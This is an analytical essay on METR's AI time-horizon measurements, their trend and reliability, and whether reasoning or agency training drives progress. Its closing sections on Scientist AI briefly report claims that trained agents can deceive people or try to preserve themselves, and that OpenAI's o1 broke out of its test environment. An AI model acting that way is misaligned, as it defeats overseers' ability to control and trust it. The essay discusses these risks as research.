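METR first measures how long tasks take people. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose four newcomers to the ferry company's program try to fix the export bug. Three succeed, in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, and the fourth gives up. The failed attempt doesn't count, so the length of the task is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's public data and reports about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead.

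The AI agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, up to a limit on tokens and time, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cases in which the agent cheated. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the horizon, the task length at which p is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that β averaged about 0.6 on the original tasks. At that slope, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.82.

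A model with a two-hour horizon has odds of success of 1 on a two-hour task. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the odds fall to 1 / 1.82², or about 0.30, which is a 23% chance of success (0.30 / 1.30). The table gives this model's chances at other lengths. The last column uses a rule associated with Toby Ord, which treats a task as a series of steps with the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work.

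| Task length in human time | METR's curve, slope 0.6 | Constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

METR also publishes 80% horizons. For this model, the 80% horizon would be only about 24 minutes.

### What counts as a long task

Before the November 2026 update, METR used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to training a classifier, and METR designs them to be self-contained and clearly specified.

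The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. A person clearly needs agency to complete such a task.

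A task that takes a person an hour may require less agency from a model. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write the code in one go and have less to look up. A newcomer to the ferry company's program might spend most of the hour opening files and learning how bookings work. A strong model could read the whole program at once and write the correct edit in its first response. A longer horizon can therefore mean that a model keeps working effectively through more steps, or that it needs fewer steps.

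The horizon measures task difficulty by how long tasks take humans, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work on its own. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a human two hours in a fraction of that time, or run for much longer and fail.

A model with a given time horizon doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Most failures therefore seem to occur because the model lacks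 something the task requires, perhaps an insight or a working habit such as running the tests, rather than because it makes random slips in a long job.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how posts sharing METR's results often imply that AI may soon replace much human knowledge work. METR warns against that conclusion. Its tasks resemble work a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project, and are tidier than most paid work.

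### The trend up to November 2026

METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its results in December 2025. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. The increase from one hour to 27 is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, which is a little slower than the rate METR reports. Growth may have sped up recently, but the figures are also hard to compare directly because METR's tasks changed between these dates.

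METR needed new tasks because models had become too capable for the old ones. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that the existing set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America, the November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. The 27-hour figure comes from the new tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't cover the judgement tasks on which models fell short. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

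### How reliable the figures are

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts, such as the newcomer who gave up on the ferry bug, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

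ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the long tasks would take an average professional longer than the times METR uses, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they let the data determine the relationship, difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed this flat stretch some time ago, so it can't explain the recent growth in their horizons. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship will hold for tasks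 longer than METR's. If there is another flat stretch, horizons could jump without much change in ability.

They also gave each model a general ability score, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. The horizon may therefore reflect overall ability at this set of tasks, and the calculation does not isolate the ability to keep working for a long time.

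The choice of tasks also affects what a time horizon measures. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it acknowledged that it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks and that the change slightly altered what it was estimating.

### Software compared with other fields

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks to see whether software was unusual. It ran almost no new experiments and mostly combined published scores with measured or estimated human completion times, so the individual results are rough. The table shows the estimates from that time, and the best models now have much longer horizons.

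| Kind of task | Form | Horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, science questions, competitive programming | One response | About 50 to 200 minutes, or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| METR's software and research tasks | Many turns | About 100 minutes | Doubling about every 4 months |
| Computer use (operating websites and desktop programs) | Many turns | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate |
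| Tesla's self-driving | Continuous driving | Estimated by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |

When the software horizon is 100 minutes, the computer-use horizon is between 1 and 2.5 minutes. METR judged that agents were about two years behind in computer use compared with software, but improving at a similar pace. It could not calculate a meaningful horizon for questions about videos because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones.

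The similarity between maths and software depends partly on how METR estimated human times. For the maths contest, a METR researcher divided the exam's 180 minutes among its 15 questions, assuming that the longest took five times as long as the shortest, which gives about 5 minutes for the shortest and 24 for the longest. METR then adjusted the times for the share of strong contestants who would solve each question, from 98% for the first to 10% for the last. If it divided by that share, as it did for one computer-use benchmark, the last question counts as four hours (24 / 0.10 = 240 minutes).

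METR made no such adjustment for its software tasks. A "four-hour" maths problem could therefore be one that a good contestant either solves in under half an hour or doesn't solve at all, while a four-hour software task involves about four hours of work. Even if a model has the same horizon in both fields, its maths horizon is poor evidence that it can work on a job for hours.

The closest thing to a newer comparison is a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which Nguyen and Fithian cite. It found that, across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, how long a task takes people poorly predicted whether AI would succeed at it. If that result holds, a single time horizon for all kinds of work would mean little, even if the measure works well for software.

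### Reasoning or heavy training

METR's 2025 comparison can support the view that reasoning drove the growth in software horizons. Software tasks take many turns, but their horizons were of the same order of magnitude as those for maths problems, which take one response, and grew at a similar rate. Models were far worse at computer-use tasks, which also take many turns. In this respect, software work was more like answering maths problems than like other agentic work. The timing also fits, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up at about the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024. Better reasoning could have improved performance in maths, science and software together.

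But these fields were also the easiest for developers to train on, because their answers take little effort to check. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up it found may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify, and METR notes that nearly all benchmark tasks have answers that are easy to verify. A developer could have used reasoning training to raise maths scores and agency training to raise software scores. Both scores would then have risen together even if neither kind of training improved the other score.

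The slow start in computer use does not settle the matter, because reasoning may have been of little help there, or developers may have trained less on such tasks. Some of the difficulty was more basic. The paper on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent that knows which button to press but misses it needs better vision before it needs better reasoning or planning. Clicking can't be the whole explanation, though, because horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read the structure of a web page as text.

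METR's comparison can't show which explanation is right because, with each new model, developers changed model size, data, reasoning training and agency training at once, often without publishing how much of each they used. To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar models that had received only one of the two kinds of training, on both single-response and multi-turn tasks.

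### The gap between test suites and real work

AI companies have begun to measure how their agents do on employees' own tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish the research tasks that staff hand to them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these results:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
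|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can convert these percentages into a rough horizon. If the typical task in each band lies at the band's geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The October figure is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR measured for the best public models on its new tasks. These estimates are loose because they are fitted to only two bands, and the March and October figures may describe different models.

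Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is far larger. For tasks on which AI succeeds 80% of the time, Naam puts the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (implying about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's. However, the 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement. It is extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and it is almost as long as METR's longest 50% horizon. At a slope of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours, still 27 times OpenAI's figure.

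The 80% comparison is also sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam lists. Researchers try things that turn out not to work. If a fifth of the tasks they hand over are impossible, even a perfect agent can't complete more than 80% of them.

Part of the gap may come from how human time is estimated. METR times people who are new to a project, and it says its figures probably overstate how long the same work would take a professional in their usual job. An estimate of two to four hours at OpenAI presumably assumes someone who knows the code. If newcomers took three times as long, OpenAI's 2.2 hours would correspond to 6.6 hours on METR's scale. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they may give agents the easier ones, or hand over harder ones as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

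The rest of the gap probably reflects real difficulty. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its own set, and that their results fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, so a shortage of computing power seems an unlikely cause there.

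OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring a run means watching for trouble and deciding when to act, which is agentic almost by definition, while writing serving code is demanding software engineering. If the agents were limited mainly by their ability to persist at a task, one might expect them to do worse at monitoring. The simplest explanation may be that monitoring is easy, but the figures show that success can vary more between two kinds of task than between two-hour and eight-hour tasks.

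### Training on similar tasks

METR's tasks also resemble the ones developers train on, including the terminal tasks that Mehta and colleagues used for RL. METR keeps some tasks private and runs them only through providers that agree not to retain the data, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But a developer doesn't need to see METR's tasks to build thousands of similar ones. Training on those tasks could make a model's horizon on METR's tasks grow faster than its ability to do other work.

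This objection can explain some of the growth but probably not all of it. If training had improved only the skills that METR tests, agents at OpenAI should have made little progress on employees' research tasks, but their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. The time horizon grew more slowly at OpenAI, doubling about every five months compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. That would be consistent with training on similar tasks having partly inflated METR's trend, but the OpenAI estimate uses only two task-length bands and is too rough to establish a difference. Internal figures could develop the same weakness, because a company that records which tasks its employees delegate and whether the agent succeeded could use those records to train on the same tasks.

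## How the label changes explanations of progress

Two people could agree that RL caused most of the recent growth in time horizons and still disagree about whether better reasoning or better agency was responsible. Their disagreement may only be about what to call repository training. There may also be no single answer, because each kind of training can make the other more effective.

### One set of gains, two answers

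A hypothetical developer's models go from a time horizon of one hour to eight, which is three doublings. In this example, the developer knows how much each kind of RL contributed, and the contributions are additive.

| Kind of RL | Doublings | If repository training counts as reasoning | If repository training counts as agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths-style problems | 1 | Reasoning | Reasoning |
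| Repository tasks | 1.5 | Reasoning | Agency |
| Other tool use | 0.5 | Agency | Agency |
| **Reasoning's share** | | **2.5 / 3 = 83%** | **1 / 3 = 33%** |

Reasoning's share of the progress is 83% if repository training is labeled reasoning training and 33% if it is labeled agency training. Measuring the doublings more precisely would not bring the two answers closer together, because both use the same figures. Someone who thinks neither label fits could count half of the repository training as reasoning, which gives 58%, but would need a reason for choosing half.

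Without repository training, the horizon would have doubled 1.5 times and reached about 2.8 hours, regardless of how that training is labeled. The result without agency training depends on what the term includes. If it means only the other tool use, the horizon would have reached 5.7 hours. If it also includes repository tasks, the horizon would have reached two hours. A question about progress is therefore clearer when it names the tasks that developers trained on.

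Classifying training by its form can also mislead readers about what it improves. Mehta and colleagues mention earlier work by their group in which a model practised following constraints in single-turn tasks. The largest gains came on multi-turn measures, including 22.1 points on a test of whether a model keeps to its instructions throughout a conversation. This training was not agency training by form, but it improved an ability that a model needs for long jobs.

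### When each kind of training helps the other

The first example assumed that gains add up, but Hybrid-Gym's results suggested that some skills in repository work are useful mainly in combination. In a second invented example, a model's success rate on a set of long tasks depends on which training it received.

| | Without agency training | With agency training |
|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning training** | 10% | 20% |
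| **With reasoning training** | 20% | 50% |

Reasoning training and agency training together add 40 points. Whichever the developer does first adds 10 points and the other then adds 30, so the second gets credit for three quarters of the gain.

One can average over both orders, which gives each kind 20 points. Game theorists call this the Shapley value, and it is a reasonable way to share a bill. But no step in either order adds 20 points, so the average doesn't describe the effect of any training that took place. The size of the joint effect is

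50 − 20 − 20 + 10 = 20 points

Reasoning training and agency training each add 10 points alone, and a model that has both gains another 20. Those extra 20 points can't be credited to either kind alone because they depend on both.

The share of the gain due to each kind of training therefore depends on the question being asked. Removing either reasoning training or agency training from the finished model would lower its score by 30 points, or 75% of the gain. Giving the original model only one of them would raise its score by 10 points, or 25% of the gain. The two shares add up to 150% when measured by removal and 50% when measured by addition.

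The size of the joint effect depends on the units. With the slope of 0.6 that METR found on its original tasks, raising the success rate from 10% to 20% equals about 1.35 doublings of the time horizon, and raising it from 10% to 50% equals about 3.66. The joint effect is 3.66 − 2 × 1.35, or about 0.96 doublings. This is 26% of the growth in the time horizon, compared with half of the gain in percentage points.

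*BIRD-RL* (2026), which trains agents to solve database problems, shows how the label affects the interpretation of a result. The model went through four stages, and the paper reports its score after each.

| Training so far | Score | Gain from the latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating reasoning | 35.2 | |
| Then imitating tool use | 39.2 | 4.0 |
| Then RL on reasoning | 40.6 | 1.4 |
| Then RL as an agent | 44.4 | 3.8 |

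Agentic RL seems to have contributed almost three times as much as reasoning RL. But it started from a model that had already gone through reasoning RL, so some of its 3.8-point gain may depend on that earlier training. Kimi-Dev's staged comparison has the same limitation. To find out how much the order matters, researchers would have to run agentic RL without the reasoning stage before it.

The choice of test tasks changed the result even more. Agentic RL added 9.33 points on database management problems but only 0.33 on those that resembled ordinary queries. On a benchmark made up mostly of queries, agentic RL would have seemed to make little difference.

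Training methods can also overlap, so that each adds less when combined with the other. The Russian company Yandex measured this for the data it used to teach a model facts (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026). A model that trained repeatedly on the same encyclopedia pages scored 59.5% on a test of their contents. Adding questions and answers raised the score by 3.2 points, adding rewritten versions raised it by 4.6, and adding both raised it by 6.9, which is 0.9 less than the sum of the separate gains. Reasoning and agency training could overlap in the same way if both teach a model to check its work.

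### Why model releases cannot settle it

Developers change pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), RL and the harness at the same time, so no one can tell from a single release what each contributed. Comparing many releases would help only if some developers had expanded only repository RL and others had expanded only maths-style RL.

Developers also have good reasons to mix different kinds of task in one RL stage. Nvidia trained *Nemotron 3 Super* on nearly all its environments together because this helped keep the model from getting worse at some tasks as it improved at others. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes a smaller mixed stage that was about 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool use in a simulated workplace and 15% practice at producing structured output. Scores rose on both MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, and τ²-bench, a customer-service test. The results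 from this stage alone don't show whether the science questions helped with customer service.

When Nvidia trains in separate stages, it changes their order from one model to the next. It found that some RL shortens a model's reasoning and can make it worse at mathematics, so it looks for an order that limits such conflicts. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the best order is "not a universal constant" and depends on how the model behaves. A stage may therefore appear to contribute more in one model than in another, even if the tasks are the same.

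Developers rarely publish how much of each kind of training they used, which outsiders would need to try to estimate each contribution statistically. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* reviews the published recipes of developers that release their models' weights. It suggests that RL on reasoning may have used most of the computing in the later training of Alibaba's Qwen3, but notes that the company gives few details. Qwen3's final RL stage combined agentic abilities, instruction following and human preferences across 20 kinds of task.

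The harness is the one ingredient that outsiders can easily change. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, with the same model in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result. It also compares GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR harness in which extra copies of the model propose and rate each action. Neither model's time horizon differed significantly between harnesses. METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, and Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, while Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

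Better harnesses are therefore unlikely to explain much of the recent growth in METR's figures, at least for models like these, but they may have mattered more for earlier models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) proposes that training on coding-agent work now teaches models what a harness once had to supply, including choosing what to try next, recovering from a failed step and deciding when a result is good enough. If so, an improvement that came from the harness one year may come from training the next, and an agent's success at a task would not show which was responsible.

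### Separating the abilities statistically

Another approach is to look for patterns in benchmark scores, without considering how the models were trained. If reasoning and agency are separate abilities, some models should be better at one than their scores on the other would suggest.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns with principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Epoch found one large component, which accounts for about half of the variation, and a second that is barely distinguishable from chance. The rest were consistent with noise.

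The large component has similar positive weights on very different tests, including the science questions of GPQA-Diamond (0.30), the easier levels of the research-maths test FrontierMath (0.25) and SWE-bench Verified (0.23). The borderline component has positive weights on agent tasks, such as office work (0.42) and computer use (0.35 and 0.37), and negative weights on video questions (−0.35) and the hardest level of FrontierMath (−0.26). Five Claude models from 2024 and 2025 scored highest on this component, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

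The method forces its components to be uncorrelated, so the lack of correlation between them is not evidence that general ability and agency are unrelated. Suppose that models take one reasoning test and one agency test, and that the scores, put on the same scale, have a correlation of 0.7. The first component is then the sum of the two scores and accounts for (1 + 0.7) / 2, or 85%, of the variation. The second is the difference between them and accounts for the other 15%. Everything that reasoning and agency have in common goes into the first component, including any improvement that agency training produced on both tests. The second measures only how much higher a model scores on one test than on the other.

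The same 85% could also arise in two ways. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines both scores. In the "contingent" world, developers pay for separate reasoning and agency programmes and expand them at the same rate. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The label would matter little in the deep world because any effective training would improve everything.

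Other analyses also find a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Factors also often correlate when the method allows it. For example, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models in which comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. That study didn't measure agency.

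The apparent strength of the common factor also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything, whatever the reason. *APTBench* (2025), which compares leading models, found that scores on general benchmarks predicted agent performance poorly. One likely cause is that the models' general scores had converged near the top, while their scores on SWE-bench Verified still ranged from about 20 to over 60.

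A 2026 extension of Epoch's index estimates four abilities at once: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. It also includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability version did.

In one analysis, SWE-Bench Pro is among the tests that best define the agentic axis. In Epoch's analysis, SWE-bench Verified contributes to general capability and is not among the tests with the largest weights in the dimension called Claudiness. A reader could therefore class repository work as agency based on the first analysis and as general ability based on the second, although the benchmarks and the models tested differ.

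The four axes also depend on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs on these scores alone produced different sets of axes. The runs gave consistent axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at every skill, and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones.

The equation also assumes that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. Hybrid-Gym's results cast doubt on that assumption for repository work. The researchers tried a version in which a task requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

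Even with complete data, none of these methods could show what caused an ability to improve. If a model scores higher on the agentic axis, the reason could be repository RL, maths-style RL or better pretraining. The analyses can show that agency and reasoning are distinct enough to measure separately, which would be necessary to test how training affects each.

### The arrival of reasoning models

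The timing of progress gives some information about its causes. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier types, best described Epoch's general index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a set of maths benchmarks. Scores jumped when reasoning models arrived and then rose two to three times as fast as before.

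The timing of the growth supports the view that the changes covered by the label "reasoning model" mattered as a group, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Epoch points out that, within the same few months, developers used more RL, let models use more computing when answering and had them write out their reasoning. The RL that followed included repository tasks as well as mathematics.

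Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up. Models must write machine-learning code, with five attempts to submit a working program and no outside tools. If reasoning training had improved how models think about code in general, WeirdML scores should have risen faster too. Epoch suggests that recent RL has not focused on this kind of set-up, which would favor explanations based on what models practise. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

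For some forecasts, the total amount of RL matters more than the label. One forecast from early 2026 attributes the faster growth in time horizons to companies rapidly expanding RL from a low base. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when RL takes up so much of companies' computing budgets that they can no longer multiply it as easily. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown so far. The label would matter for this forecast if companies could no longer expand one kind of RL but could still expand the other, for example because good repositories became scarce while maths problems remained easy to produce.

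Researchers can also measure how much a model achieves without written reasoning. DeepSeek tested V3.2 with long reasoning switched on and off, which gives a rough estimate. The table converts the scores from these tests into time horizons, using the slope of 0.6 from METR's tasks.

| Benchmark | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.1% | 73.1% | 0.1 |
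| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.1% | 46.4% | 0.6 |
| MCP-Mark | 26.5% | 38.0% | 0.9 |

Long reasoning lengthened the horizon by about 6% on repository repair, 56% on command-line work and 85% on work in outside software. These figures are approximate because the slope may differ between benchmarks. At the recent rate of horizon growth measured by METR, even the largest gain would equal little more than three months of progress.

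Ryan Greenblatt has estimated time horizons for maths problems that models must answer without writing any reasoning. Longer written reasoning can't explain growth in that measure, so the measure helps show how much models can work out internally.

Neither comparison shows how much of the growth came from reasoning training, because a model keeps the effects of that training even when it doesn't write out its reasoning. To measure this, researchers would need a version of the model that had never received the training.

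### An experiment that would identify the shares

Researchers could create such versions from one base model by varying three kinds of RL. They would include or omit RL on maths-style problems, and do the same for RL on tool use outside software. For repository tasks, they would use no RL, single-turn RL or multi-turn RL. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 models, including one with no RL.

| Comparison | What it would measure |
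|---|---|
| Single-turn repository RL against none | What a model learns from repository problems without acting |
| Multi-turn against single-turn repository RL | What it gains from acting and seeing the results |
| Effect of multi-turn repository RL with and without maths-style RL | Whether reasoning training makes practice as an agent more useful |
| Multi-turn repository RL against other tool-use RL | Whether the gains depend on practising software |

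The single-turn and multi-turn versions would need the same tasks and hidden tests, because earlier experiments often changed the scoring along with the number of turns. Mixing the kinds of task within each run would prevent the order of stages from affecting the result. A model that received several kinds of RL would also have trained for longer, so some control models would need twice as much of one kind. Multi-turn attempts take more computing, so the researchers would have to decide whether to give both repository versions the same number of attempts or the same amount of computing.

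Every model would then take single-response tests, such as maths and science, and multi-turn tests inside and outside software. If repository training is mainly reasoning training, the single-turn version should provide most of the benefit, and maths scores should rise. If it is mainly agency training, the multi-turn version should do much better on long tasks, including those outside software, with little change in maths scores. If the skills work only together, repository RL should help much more in models that have also had maths-style RL.

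*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows why the experiment would need both kinds of test. The researchers compared small models before and after multi-turn RL on coding, database queries, tool use and a puzzle about crossing a frozen lake. To judge single decisions, they put both versions of a four-billion-parameter model in the same situation and sampled 16 actions from each. The trained version did better in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of the puzzle situations, although it completed more tasks overall.

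The trained model's advantage appeared after mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action, it chose the better next step in 67.3% of coding cases and 65.7% of puzzle cases. Continuing from the same errors, it completed 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original model. It also did relatively better late in an attempt. The average step had not improved, which a test of whole tasks alone would not have shown. In a test of single steps alone, the training would have appeared to achieve nothing.

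When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, the trained models' lead shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. The 12 models should therefore take the multi-turn tests under several turn limits, because agency training would look less valuable under a tight limit than under a generous one.

The result would also depend on the amount of training and the number of attempts each test allows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment that controlled both pretraining and RL for chess models with 20 million to 680 million parameters. When a model had one attempt at a puzzle, RL consistently helped, and the best share of compute to use for RL tended to rise with total compute. When a model had 16 attempts, RL helped less, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Researchers would have to repeat the software experiment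 at several scales before applying its shares to the largest models.

Small joint effects would be hard to detect. On 500 tasks, a success rate of about 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points. The joint effect combines four such scores, which doubles the standard error to about 4.5 points if their errors are independent. A joint effect of 20 points, as in the invented example, would be obvious, but one of five points could easily be due to chance. Researchers would also need to repeat the training runs, because two runs with the same setup can produce different models.

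Small models would make the experiment affordable, but their results might not hold for large ones. Yandex found that several ways of rewriting training data helped in small experiments, but that the gains were no longer statistically significant when it combined the methods, scaled them up or tested them in the intended set-up.

Some developers may already have most of the models needed for a simpler version with only two ingredients. According to *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, the Chinese company Zhipu AI made GLM-4.5 by training separate experts in reasoning, general chat and agent work from the same base model, then using them to teach a final model. Testing the base, the reasoning expert and the agent expert on both kinds of benchmark would fill three of the four cells in the second invented example. The fourth would require another training run that applies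 both kinds of RL to one model. The final GLM-4.5 would not fill that cell because it learned from the experts' outputs, including those of the chat expert.

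## Whether a developer could advance reasoning and withhold agency

Zhipu AI trained separate expert models for reasoning and agency, which suggests that a developer could train only the reasoning expert. The resulting model would solve hard problems but have no practice at long tasks. Some of the people who most want such a model would go further and avoid training AI to pursue outcomes at all.

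### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves, and that experiments have already shown this to be possible. They propose an alternative called Scientist AI, a system without agency. It would help human researchers, including those who work on AI safety, and serve as a guardrail on the agents that other developers build anyway.

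Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing the idea. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces the problem to the assistant role. Developers train assistants to please people, which teaches a model to consider the effects of its outputs. This can lead to flattery and unintended goals. The core of Scientist AI is a "Predictor" whose only aim is to model the world accurately, and LawZero would never train it to act or hold a conversation.

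At the ferry company, a predictor could estimate the probability that the quick fix would charge a customer twice, but it would not edit the program. As a guardrail, it could check each edit a coding agent proposed, and other software could block any edit with an estimate above 1%.

Fornasiere and colleagues, writing for LawZero, divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the available means of acting) and goal-directedness. They argue that understanding of any depth can exist without a preference about how events turn out, so a developer could increase intelligence while limiting the other two. In July 2026, a team led by Bengio published a mathematical safety case for a predictor of this kind. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the danger as AI systems becoming goal-directed because developers train them to imitate people and optimise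 for outcomes.

Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that training is unlikely to produce an agentic predictor by accident, because such predictors make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors. This is reassuring if nothing in the training favors agency, but much less so for RL, which searches for whatever scores well and can find a very rare kind of model if that kind gets more reward.

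Scientist AI is therefore a stricter proposal than leaving out agency training. Even training on maths problems with checkable answers rewards a model for outcomes. A developer who trained only on such problems would produce a model with few affordances and no practice at long tasks, but by LawZero's argument, the model might still have goals.

### The argument that tools become agents

The best-known case against this approach is Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A "tool AI" only supplies information, and people approve and carry out every action. Gwern argues that such tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents trained by RL, because an agent can act for itself and learn how to learn. In the ferry example, an agent could find the invoice file itself, while a tool would depend on someone to include it in the prompt.

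*Tools want to become agents* describes another route from tool to agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge. A tool asked for the cheapest way to keep the ferry company's exports correct might recommend letting an AI watch the repository and repair faults as they appear. It could recommend this without any desire for power, and the company could decline, though it might not want to.

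*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The page also points out that companies want agents because their customers want them.

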